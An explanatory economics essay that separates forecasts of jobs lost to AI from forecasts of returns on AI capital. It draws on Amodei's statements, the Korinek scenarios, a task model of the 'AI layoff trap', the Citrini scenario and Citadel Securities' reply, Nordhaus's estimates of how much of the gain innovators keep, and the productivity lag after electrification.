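# Separating forecasts of jobs lost to AI from forecasts of returns on AI investment

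## Forecasts of jobs lost to AI and of returns on AI investment

Forecasts of labour displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how many people will lose tasks, hours or jobs because a machine or program now does what they did. Forecasts of the return on AI capital estimate how much profit firms and investors will make relative to what they have put into AI chips, data centres, models and deployment. Either kind of forecast can come true without the other, and the two are often about different firms. People often treat them as a single forecast because they reason that a technology able to replace workers must be worth a great deal to whoever owns it.

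The firms fall into two groups, builders and adopters. Builders (chip makers, data-centre owners and model developers) supply AI. Adopters, such as banks and hospitals, buy AI and use it in their own work. Builders account for most of the capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, while most of the jobs at stake are at adopters. Shareholders' returns depend on the price they paid for their shares as well as on later profits, so someone who pays too much for shares in a very profitable company can still lose money.

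Differences in what forecasts measure also cause confusion. A forecast of job losses can count tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Automating one task within a job may not eliminate the job. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a nurse who hands charting and supply orders to AI and spends more time talking with patients. A forecast of investment returns can refer to revenue (sales before costs), profit, profit per dollar invested, or a rise in a share price.

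### A specimen of each forecast

The best-known forecast of jobs lost to AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and it has changed considerably. In May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". In May 2026 he described people who automate 90% of a job and then spend all their time on the remaining 10%, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw "a decent possibility" that AI "still causes significant enduring job loss" despite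 all efforts to prevent it.

Those are four different forecasts. A wiped-out job no longer exists, but a disrupted job may only involve different work. The May 2026 version is about tasks and could come true without any job losses. The June version gives no percentage or date. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg presents this as a clash with Amodei, which is partly right, but a one-year forecast for all workers and a five-year forecast for junior office staff could both come true.

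Amodei has also forecast AI revenue. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he found it hard to see how there would not be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030", apparently for the industry as a whole. That is a forecast of sales, and a developer with enormous sales can still earn a poor return. Amodei explained that data centres take a year or two to build, so a developer must order computing before it knows what it will sell. If Anthropic committed itself to $1 trillion a year of computing and took in $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, and being off by a single year in the growth rate would be enough to cause this. He expects AI to match "a country of geniuses" within a few years, but thinks a firm could go bankrupt by betting on that.

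### From AI ability to lost jobs

A forecast of jobs lost to AI requires estimates of what AI can do, how widely employers will adopt it, which tasks it will then take over, and how many jobs will disappear as a result. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, cover only the first of these.

Amodei described several stages between AI writing most code and a fall in demand for software engineers. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Later it does 90% of everything an engineer does, including testing and writing memos, and eventually all of it. He places a 90% fall in demand for engineers after these stages. He expects that fall, but he complained to Patel that people had mistaken his forecast about lines of code for a forecast about engineers.

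AI can also do more work than people use it for. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) describes research by Anthropic in which actual adoption was a fraction of what the tools could perform. A review from the think tank Brookings distinguishes exposure, the likelihood that AI will augment or replace an occupation's work, from usage, which is how people in that occupation already use AI. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. A forecaster who estimates job losses directly from exposure scores leaves out how much workers actually use AI.

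In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how AI's use across tasks could affect employment, but they assign no probabilities to their scenarios. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it 40% of the times those tasks come up, or for 12% of all tasks performed. AI does three quarters of these tasks outright and helps a worker with the rest, so it automates 9% of all tasks. New tasks and occupations also bring labour back into production, an effect called reinstatement. One new task for people appears for every four that AI automates, which reduces the net loss to just under 7%. Employment in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) falls 3.9% below its mid-2026 level, and overall unemployment is 4.6% instead of 3.8%. In the extreme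 scenario, AI can affect 50% of tasks and people use it 60% of the times those tasks come up. AI does nine tenths of the tasks it is used for outright, and no new tasks appear. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% and unemployment reaches 11.9%.

Whether higher output per worker reduces employment also depends on customer demand. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises and employment falls, because people do not buy much more food when the checkout costs less to run. Where a lower price brings in many more customers, as may happen with software or health care, the same saving can leave employment unchanged or raise it.

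Tawil sorts commentators on AI and jobs into three camps. The alarmed, including Amodei and Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect several decades of gradual change, because AI still fails at some complex work, firms must reorganise before they can use it, and somebody has to check its output. (If a system is right 99% of the time and nobody knows where the errors are, staff may have to check everything.) The excited, such as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, expect AI to create more work than it removes.

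According to Tawil, the camps disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear. The first dispute also matters for returns, since AI that nobody adopts earns nothing, but the second has little to do with them. Investors barely come up in the jobs debate, except where Tawil notes that the savings from AI will raise profits, lower prices, or both. He is making a point about employment, because either way somebody has more money to spend on other people's work. But how the savings are split between profits and lower prices also largely determines whether investment in AI pays off.

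### From cost saved to return on capital

The second chain starts when AI takes over a task and saves money. The next steps are the price the seller charges, the profit left after expenses, and the ratio of that profit to the sum invested.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to cut 40 clerical jobs at $60,000 each, saving $2.4 million a year. It pays $1.4 million a year in AI fees and $0.4 million for people to check the output, which leaves $0.6 million. If the insurer spent $6 million rebuilding its systems, it earns 10% a year on that investment before depreciation. If rival insurers then do the same and competition lowers premiums until the $0.6 million is gone, the return falls to zero, but the 40 jobs are still lost.

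The builder's return is vulnerable in a similar way. If serving this customer costs $0.6 million of the $1.4 million fee, and the customer's share of the builder's spending on chips and training was $8 million, the builder also earns 10%. If a competitor then offers an equally good model for $0.7 million, the builder must match the price, and its return falls to about 1%. The insurer now earns about 22%, assuming it has not yet had to cut its premiums. Economists call the share of a technology's total benefit that its suppliers keep as profit surplus capture. In this example, that share falls sharply even though the technology does the same work as before.

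For builders, the main dispute is whether prices will fall that far. Amodei expects three or four large developers, as in cloud computing, because entering the market takes so much money and skill. With so few sellers, each deciding for itself how much to supply, prices can stay above cost (economists call this a Cournot equilibrium). Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the next-best model is, so the developer must always stay ahead, and that AI research spreads unusually fast between firms. Amodei thinks models differ more than cloud services do, but he conceded that if AI can eventually build AI models by itself, any one seller's advantage might disappear, along with that of most other businesses.

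A developer can lose its return by investing too much, even when prices hold. In Amodei's stylised example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing that it committed to in advance. It uses half of the computing to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers buy a third less than the developer expected, revenue is $100 billion and profit is zero, though the AI is as capable as before.

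### Where the chains part

Both forecasts depend on what AI can do, how widely it is adopted and which tasks it automates, which is why they so often appear together. Job losses also depend on customer demand, the creation of new tasks and how easily people find other work. Returns also depend on competition, running costs and how much the companies building AI have spent. Four outcomes are therefore possible: both forecasts come true, only the jobs forecast does, only the returns forecast does, or neither does.

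| | Good returns on AI capital | Poor returns on AI capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast displacement** | A few sellers keep prices high while offices cut junior staff. | Sellers undercut one another, and cheap AI replaces junior staff everywhere. |
| **Slow displacement** | Employers keep their staff and pay well for tools that speed them up. | Checking eats up the time saved, and data centres stand half empty. |

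A fall in the price of AI can increase job losses while lowering returns on AI investment, because a price cut that hurts the builder gives every adopter a stronger reason to automate. Fast displacement with poor returns is therefore plausible.

Job losses and poor returns on AI investment can coexist in two ways. A single adopter can shed workers and still earn little on its AI project, like the insurer after its rivals caught up. Or adopters can cut jobs, perhaps at a large profit, while builders lose money on the chips and models that made the cuts possible. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. A survey of disappointed adopters, for example, is little help in judging a chip maker's profits.

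The third sense covers a whole economy over the same years and requires national statistics. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers, about 60% in Korinek and colleagues' starting point. Timing makes all three harder to interpret for a general-purpose technology, one that firms use across most of the economy, such as steam, electricity or computing. Such technologies have taken time to show up in productivity statistics, a delay called the productivity lag, so low returns in the early years may reflect only that delay.

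In Korinek and colleagues' equations, productivity and displacement are only loosely linked. The rise in TFP is approximately the labour share, times the share of tasks affected, times the share of occasions on which people use AI, times the (logarithmic) cost saving on each use. For the middle scenario that gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The share of AI use that replaces workers rather than helps them is not a factor in this calculation, but it greatly affects the labour share, because the whole wage bill of an automated task moves to capital however small the saving. For example, if a machine does for $95 what people did for $100, the economy gains only $5 even though those workers lose $100 of paid work.

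The return to capital also moves separately from displacement. In the extreme scenario it rises from 6.5% to 8.3% a year, or to 10.3% if new capital is harder to come by. If investors will supply any amount at the usual return, they keep building until the return is back at 6.5%, with AI automating exactly the same tasks. Heavy displacement is therefore compatible with an unchanged return, even in a model where AI works very well. These figures cover all capital, since the paper does not separate computing from other assets, and its assumption of perfect competition excludes the pricing power that Amodei counts on, so they can't be used to predict what an AI developer will earn.

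### Two common slips

Poor returns on AI investment suggest that jobs are safe only if returns are poor because AI does the work badly. Returns may instead be poor because competition has driven down the price of AI, which makes replacing workers cheaper, or because builders spent too much or too soon. If a data centre's owner goes bankrupt, a new owner can keep it running. Poor returns do affect jobs in one way, since disappointed investors may refuse to fund the next generation of models and so slow improvements in AI. That would delay further displacement, but employers could still use the models they already have.

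The opposite mistake is to assume that investors will profit because jobs will be lost. Patel came close to this when he put human wages at around $50 trillion a year and asked why, on Amodei's timelines, Anthropic should not want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. The wage bill is roughly the most that employers would pay for AI that did the same work, but the amount they actually pay depends on what competing sellers charge. Amodei made a similar point about medicine, saying that if AI cures diseases, drug companies and AI companies will divide some of the value, but an enormous part will go to patients, who will gain far more than they pay. Even if the companies building AI make high profits, people who buy their shares may not, because the share price may already reflect expectations of still higher profits.

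## Economic models in which jobs are lost and profits do not rise

Economists mostly study automation with a task model, in which making a product means completing a set of tasks and a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) both build on the version that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s.

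In that version, machines take over tasks from workers (the displacement effect). This also makes the product cheaper to make, so customers buy more of it and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). Whether wages rise or fall at first depends on which effect is larger. Over a longer period, new tasks and occupations are added (reinstatement). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that reinstatement has largely made up for displacement in the past, but they cite a finding by David Autor and colleagues that displacement has intensified over the last four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

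### So-so automation

The displacement effect depends on how many tasks machines take over, and the productivity effect depends on how much money they save. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker still takes over the whole task, so it can displace many people while adding almost nothing to productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on wages to make its product, then automates $10 worth of those tasks with a machine that does them for $9. The machine now does a tenth of the work, but total costs fall by only 1%. If the firm passes the saving on and customers keep spending the same total amount, it sells about 1% more and needs about 1% more labour for the remaining tasks, so employment falls by about 9%. If the machine cost $5 instead, the price would fall by 5%, sales would rise by about 5%, and employment would fall by a little over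 5%. In either case, sales would have to grow by about 11% to bring back every lost job. Customers might buy 11% more of some products after a 5% price cut, but are very unlikely to after a 1% cut.

If the machine really costs $9 to supply, including an ordinary return for its maker, then the most anyone can gain is $1. Once rival firms also have the machine, competition passes that $1 to customers, as it did with the insurer's savings, and profits return to their original level.

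Suppose a firm pays an AI supplier $9 for work that used to cost $10. The firm saves only $1, but if the supplier's own cost is $3, the supplier makes $6 and the technology has cut the cost of doing the work by 70%. Small savings for adopters can therefore mean either that the technology is weak or that its supplier has enough market power to charge nearly as much as the workers did.

### The AI Layoff Trap

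In that example, profits at worst stay the same. They can fall in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which takes into account that workers are also customers.

The model describes an industry of N identical firms. Each firm starts with L tasks, each done by one worker for a wage w. AI can do a task for c, so automating it saves s = w − c, but the firm must also pay to integrate AI into its operations. It automates the easiest tasks first, so integration costs rise with each task. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

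On the demand side, workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. When AI takes someone's job, a new job or government benefits replace a share η of the lost wage. For every task that firms automate, the industry therefore loses sales of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

All firms sell at the same market price, so they share this loss equally. A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. It continues until the next task would cost as much to integrate as it brings in, at

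α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Firms that could bind each other to maximise their joint profits would count the whole loss and stop earlier, at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

Both shares must lie between zero and one. They differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. This difference is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss itself, and grows with the number of competitors.

Automating is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, even if its manager foresees the fall in demand perfectly and has discussed it with every competitor. Investors may even reward the firm for automating. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its shares jumped 25%, according to Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* The higher share price reflects what investors expected Block to gain, but not the sales that other firms may lose.

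Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with an AI that costs 30% of the wage (c/w = 0.30), workers who spend half their income in the industry (λ = 0.5), and displaced workers who recover 30% of their lost pay (η = 0.30). The saving from replacing a worker is then s = 0.70w, and the industry loses ℓ = 0.5 × 0.70w = 0.35w in spending. With a very large number of firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so competing firms automate 0.70w/k of their tasks, twice the 0.35w/k that would maximise their joint profits. If k equals w, these amounts are 70% and 35% of the workforce.

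Their profit equation then shows what firms earn. Compared with no automation at all, each firm's profit changes by

L(sα − ℓᾱ − ½kα²),

where ᾱ is the average automation share across the industry. Putting in the competitive share α = s/k gives (Ls/k)(s/2 − ℓ). Here s/2 and ℓ are both 0.35w, so the change is zero. Firms replace 70% of their workers and earn nothing extra. For every $100 a firm used to pay in wages, it saves $49 after paying for AI, spends $24.50 on integration and loses $24.50 in sales.

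The same equation gives the other cases below, all with k = w and a very large number of firms. Amounts are in dollars per $100 of original wages.

| Case | Jobs replaced | Saving after AI fees | Integration cost | Lost sales | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 70% | 49.0 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Firms limit automation jointly | 35% | 24.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | +6.1 |
| One firm refuses to automate | 0% | 0 | 0 | 24.5 | −24.5 |
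| Firms compete, workers recover 60% of lost pay | 70% | 49.0 | 24.5 | 14.0 | +10.5 |
| Firms compete, workers recover nothing | 70% | 49.0 | 24.5 | 35.0 | −10.5 |
| Firms compete, AI costs 70% of the wage | 30% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | −6.0 |

The exact zero is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Profits rise or fall with the share of lost pay that workers recover, while the share of jobs lost stays at 70%. Two industries could therefore lay off the same share of staff, with profits rising in one and falling in the other. The last row is a case of so-so automation. Firms replace fewer people because the saving is small, but lost sales still outweigh what they save.

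Profits can also rise. With seven firms instead of very many, each firm bears a larger part of the damage, replaces 65% of its workers and gains about $1.60. If integration cost nothing, firms would replace all their workers and gain $35 at the original values. In that case, profits fall only when s is smaller than ℓ, and every firm would then have been better off if none had automated.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that competition leaves both workers and owners worse off than joint restraint would. This does not prove that automation lowers profits, because firms can earn less than they would have with joint restraint and still earn more than before AI arrived, as in the fourth row.

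The model also covers only adopters. In the main example, they pay $21 in AI fees for every $100 of original wages. That money leaves the industry and goes to builders, whose costs and investments are not in the equations. An industry could be in the trap while its AI suppliers earn high profits.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax most of their assumptions and find that firms still automate more than is good for them as a group. Their result for the level of profit depends more on the assumptions.

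The basic model holds wages fixed. In reality, layoffs tend to push wages down, which makes workers cheaper relative to AI and slows automation. The paper shows that this delays the problem without removing it, and that if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, the incentive to automate would disappear only because workers had become poor. Falling wages do raise profits, however. If wages fall by a fifth in the main example, s becomes 0.50 and ℓ becomes 0.28 (as shares of the original wage), firms automate half their tasks, and they earn about $8.50 more per $100 of original wages than before AI. They pay less to the workers they keep, and they lose only half of each wage cut in sales because workers spend only half their income in the industry.

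The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. Letting them spend part of their profits there changes little in the main example, because their spending multiplies the change in profits caused by automation, and that change is zero in this case. Where automation does raise profits, owners' spending raises them further.

Treating firms as identical hides the differences in their profits. Suppose one firm's integration costs are 30% lower than everyone else's. It automates all its tasks and gains $10.50 per $100 of original wages, while the average firm in the same market gains nothing and a firm that can't automate loses $24.50. Investors who picked the firm with lower costs would do well.

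Another assumption of the basic model is that firms keep producing the same amount, which matters more for welfare than for profits. Lower demand therefore reduces prices rather than output, and people who keep their incomes can buy more. In an extension where AI also raises output, each firm automates even more to take customers from its rivals, but no firm gains market share because they all do the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their welfare measure, which counts money rather than goods, understates what consumers gain in this case.

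η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, probably matters most, and its value for AI is unknown. The paper predicts that it will stay below 1, because workers who lost jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. It should rise over time as people retrain and new occupations appear. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs and η went above 1, automation would add to demand and competing firms would automate too little.

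The paper proposes a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, about 35% of the wage in the main example, to make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose as a result. In the model, a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not slow automation, since neither changes what a firm saves by automating the next task. The paper describes the trap as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would be evidence for the trap, and the paper suggests looking for them in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

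### The Citrini scenario and Citadel Securities' reply

A more dramatic version of the argument moved share prices in February 2026. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah, is explicitly a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

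The main mechanism in Citrini Research's scenario is a loop in which AI improves, firms lay off office workers, those workers spend less, and the firms that sell to them buy more AI to protect their margins. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so weak demand does not slow AI spending as it would slow most investment. Office workers earn and spend so much that, in the scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%.

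Profits disappear in other ways too. A software company that charges per user loses 15% of its licences when its customers cut 15% of their staff. Delivery apps such as DoorDash lose their margins because AI agents compare twenty competitors before placing an order. Software companies then default on their loans, and well-paid borrowers with excellent credit records begin to fall behind on their mortgages.

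In the essay, the downturn does not ruin the companies building AI infrastructure. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, is still reporting record revenue after the consumer economy has started to weaken, and the largest data-centre owners are spending $150–200 billion a quarter. The essay thus combines fast job displacement and poor returns for the stock market as a whole with what look like very good returns on AI capital, though people often read it as a forecast that AI will be a bad investment.

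Real investors reacted similarly. DoorDash shares fell 6.6% and American Express 7.2% the following Monday, against about 1% for the S&P 500, according to a LessWrong thread about the essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Shah confirmed to the press that his hedge fund had bet against companies it expected AI to disrupt, so he stood to gain from such falls. The falls show that investors found the idea plausible enough to sell, which is weak evidence that it will happen.

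The large trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It begins with data from the time: unemployment of 4.28%, an 11% rise over a year in advertised jobs for software engineers, and a stable share of people using AI at work every day. These figures were fair evidence that the crisis had not already begun, but they could not rule one out in 2028.

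Citadel Securities also argued that the cost of computing would slow displacement. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing than anyone uses now. Demand would drive up the price, and firms would keep a worker for any task where computing cost more. This is a good reason to expect slower job losses, at least while chips and electricity are scarce. The higher price would also raise the earnings of anyone who already owns a data centre, so if Citadel Securities is right, displacement would be slow and data centre builders would earn good returns.

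Its other main argument is that output can't keep rising while all spending collapses, because everything an economy produces is counted as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. Profits don't vanish, since owners reinvest them, spend them or pay tax on them. This counts against Citrini Research's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in national accounts but never circulates. It doesn't refute the rest of Citrini's scenario, in which data-centre investment rises while consumption weakens, and output is falling by mid-2027.

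Citadel Securities thinks that demand would suffer a lasting collapse only if adoption sped up, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, there were almost no new investment opportunities, and computing grew without limit. Readers in the LessWrong thread focused on the assumption about governments. Some asked why the US Federal Reserve could not simply create money and hand it out. Others answered that the Fed's ability to do this does not guarantee that it would do enough in time, and that investors should worry about even a 5% chance of failure. The assumption about governments is the weakest part of the scenario, but the crash depends on it more than the job losses do. High unemployment doesn't require a collapse in demand. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9% while the return to capital rises.

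The columnist Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, raised the simpler objection that if competition wipes out DoorDash's margins, the money goes to diners who pay less for delivery, drivers who earn more, and restaurants that keep more of each order. All of them can spend it elsewhere, which weakens the case for a slump. Barro's point also strengthens the case for poor returns, because gains that go to customers and workers do not go to shareholders.

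### How much of the gain innovators keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how innovators and their customers have divided the gains from innovation. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $80. If the innovator keeps 7% of the saving, it charges $81.40, and buyers get the other $18.60. Patents then expire, rivals copy the idea and better products arrive. If these reduce the innovator's share by a fifth every year, the share falls to between 2% and 3% after five years.

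Those are Nordhaus's central figures for American business outside farming. He compared profit margins with productivity growth from 1948 to 2001, reasoning that if innovators kept much of what they created, margins would be clearly higher when productivity grew faster. They were only slightly higher. His main estimates of the share innovators initially keep range from about 6% to 10%. He could not use the same data to measure how quickly that share erodes, so he took a rate of 20% a year from research on how long firms keep renewing their patents. Adding up the benefits over all future years, with less weight on later ones, he concluded that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total benefit to society. His other estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

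Nordhaus's 2.2% figure counts only profit above a normal return, which is what investors would ordinarily expect for tying up their money and taking the risk. Innovators can therefore do well while capturing only 2.2% of the surplus. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a technology and a normal return is 10% a year. The first $100 million of profit each year is not counted. If the technology also brings society benefits worth $10 billion today, after all costs including the normal return, innovators keep about $220 million of those benefits on top of their 10% a year. Across the economy, Nordhaus found that innovation added only about 0.19 percentage points a year to the rate of profit on capital, while American nonfinancial corporations earned an average of 5.9% after tax over four decades, close to their cost of capital.

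His result therefore supports the view that a very useful technology need not make capital unusually profitable, but not a forecast that investors will lose money. The result is also an average over different industries. Drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farmers and the makers of farm machinery became far more productive without becoming especially profitable. AI could resemble either, depending largely on how hard its suppliers compete on price.

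The share of the benefits that companies keep matters more to investors who pay a high price for shares. Nordhaus took the computer, software and communications companies of the late 1990s, which made up about 5% of the American economy, and assumed that their productivity was growing by 15% a year. That created about $75 billion of new benefits annually. If the companies kept 90% of those benefits and rivals reduced that share only slowly, they would have been worth $5.8 trillion more, close to the actual rise in their value between 1995 and 2000. (A footnote gives the share as half instead of 90%.) If they kept 7%, the increase would have been $410 billion, about a fourteenth as much. Buyers at the top of the market could be right about the technology and still pay far too much by overestimating how much of its value the companies would keep. Profits in these industries were negative in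 2000.

Nordhaus thought high capture especially unlikely there because new firms could enter easily and because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. He gave the example of encyclopedias, which once took many scholars and editors to produce and which Microsoft was by then giving away online. A trained AI model also costs almost nothing to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, so the owners of computing hardware have something scarcer to sell than an encyclopedia.

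Nordhaus's figures also bear on Citadel Securities' argument that owners will spend their profits. He calculated that an unexpected rise of one percentage point in productivity growth would increase what the economy can produce by 1% in the first year. Shareholders, feeling richer, would increase their consumption by about 0.24% of output, or roughly a quarter of the extra production. The rest would need other buyers. When companies capture little of the surplus, those buyers are mostly ordinary customers paying lower prices, and lower prices help them only if they still have incomes.

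### Models in which capital gains

In many models, including a recent one by Yango, automation raises the return to capital. Yango's households work, save and retire, and firms combine labour with ordinary capital and a separate stock of AI capital. When AI improves, firms want more capital than households have saved, so the return on all capital rises, most of all on AI capital. The effect is strongest at the start and then fades. Yango contrasts this with longer lives, which lower returns because people save more for retirement.

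Wages rise in the main version of Yango's model, because AI takes over some tasks but makes labour as a whole more productive. They fall only if the ease of substituting AI for workers exceeds a threshold that he considers well above standard estimates. Returns are good in both cases, so even here one can infer little from them about what has happened to workers. The standard estimates may be a poor guide, since much of the evidence behind them concerns industrial robots and earlier software, and AI can now do a much wider range of office work.

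Yango's model produces high returns partly because it assumes that producers keep a constant markup over cost, so competition can't reduce their margins in the way that Nordhaus measured. The supply of AI capital could also catch up quickly. Yango cites estimates by Korinek and a co-author that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000%. At those rates, spending per unit of output falls by almost 90% a year. If prices fall with costs, most of that saving goes to customers. Financial evidence is needed to show whether prices do fall that way, and how much revenue a data centre needs to cover its costs.

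In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose and owners gained while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote about it to the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong during the debate over the Citrini essay. According to Lichtenberg, Allen told Armstrong that he dates an Engels' pause in the United States and Britain to the early 1970s. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had gone mostly to corporate profits. Owners can apparently gain while wages stagnate for decades without the collapse in demand that Citrini Research described.

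Capital can receive a larger share of income without earning a higher return. If yearly profits rise from $30 billion to $40 billion while the capital used to earn them grows from $300 billion to $400 billion, each dollar of capital still earns 10% a year, even though workers may have lost a good deal of income to owners.

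## National statistics on the productivity lag after electrification and computing

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Computers spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995. A similar lag could leave investors in AI waiting many years for a good return. The lag would support a forecast of fast job losses with poor returns only if workers lost their jobs during the wait, and national statistics provide some evidence on whether that happened in the earlier cases.

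### Electric power in American factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, in a short paper called *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos.

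Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts connected each machine to a shaft, so the machines had to stand in rows. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant.

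The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the line shafts. From the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts, became the usual method only after the First World War. Even then the change was far from complete, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

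Replacing steam with electricity saved little money by itself. Energy made up only about 0.5–3% of a factory's production costs, so the 20–25% saving in coal typical of group drive cut total costs by less than 1%. Unit drive let factories arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the others. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so they probably overstate an ordinary factory's gains.

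David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the long delay mainly to old factories. Scrapping a working steam-powered plant was unprofitable, so owners often added motors to existing equipment. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor. In the 1920s, firms built many new plants and could design them around unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

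Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919, and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. It also tended to accelerate most in the industries that most increased their use of individual electric motors. David used this relationship to attribute about half of the acceleration to electrification. The relationship is a correlation between industries, so it may partly reflect fast-growing industries building more new factories.

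The table combines Devine's figures on power with his figures on manufacturing inputs and output, recalculated so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Hours worked | Output | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 139 | 158 | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 174 | 222 | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 165 | 364 | 220 | 107 |

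David and Wright give as much weight as electrification to the end of mass immigration, which had brought more than a million Europeans a year before 1914. Relative to prices in general, an hour of factory labour cost 50–70% more after 1920 than it had a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* also mentions the spread of large firms run by salaried managers. Ford cut the time from iron ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in five years, and moving materials faster takes good management as well as electric motors.

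Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject the claim that electricity drove TFP growth through its indirect effects on other industries. They rebuilt the estimates for 38 sectors and allowed for workers' better education, which lowered estimated TFP growth in the private economy from 1.7% to 1.3% a year for 1899–1941. A group of "great inventions" that includes electricity accounted for just under 40% of that growth. The group's contribution rose gradually from about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 1900s to just over 0.8 in the 1930s. These results count against David's explanation of the surge more than against the lag, since the great inventions still contributed most at the end of the period.

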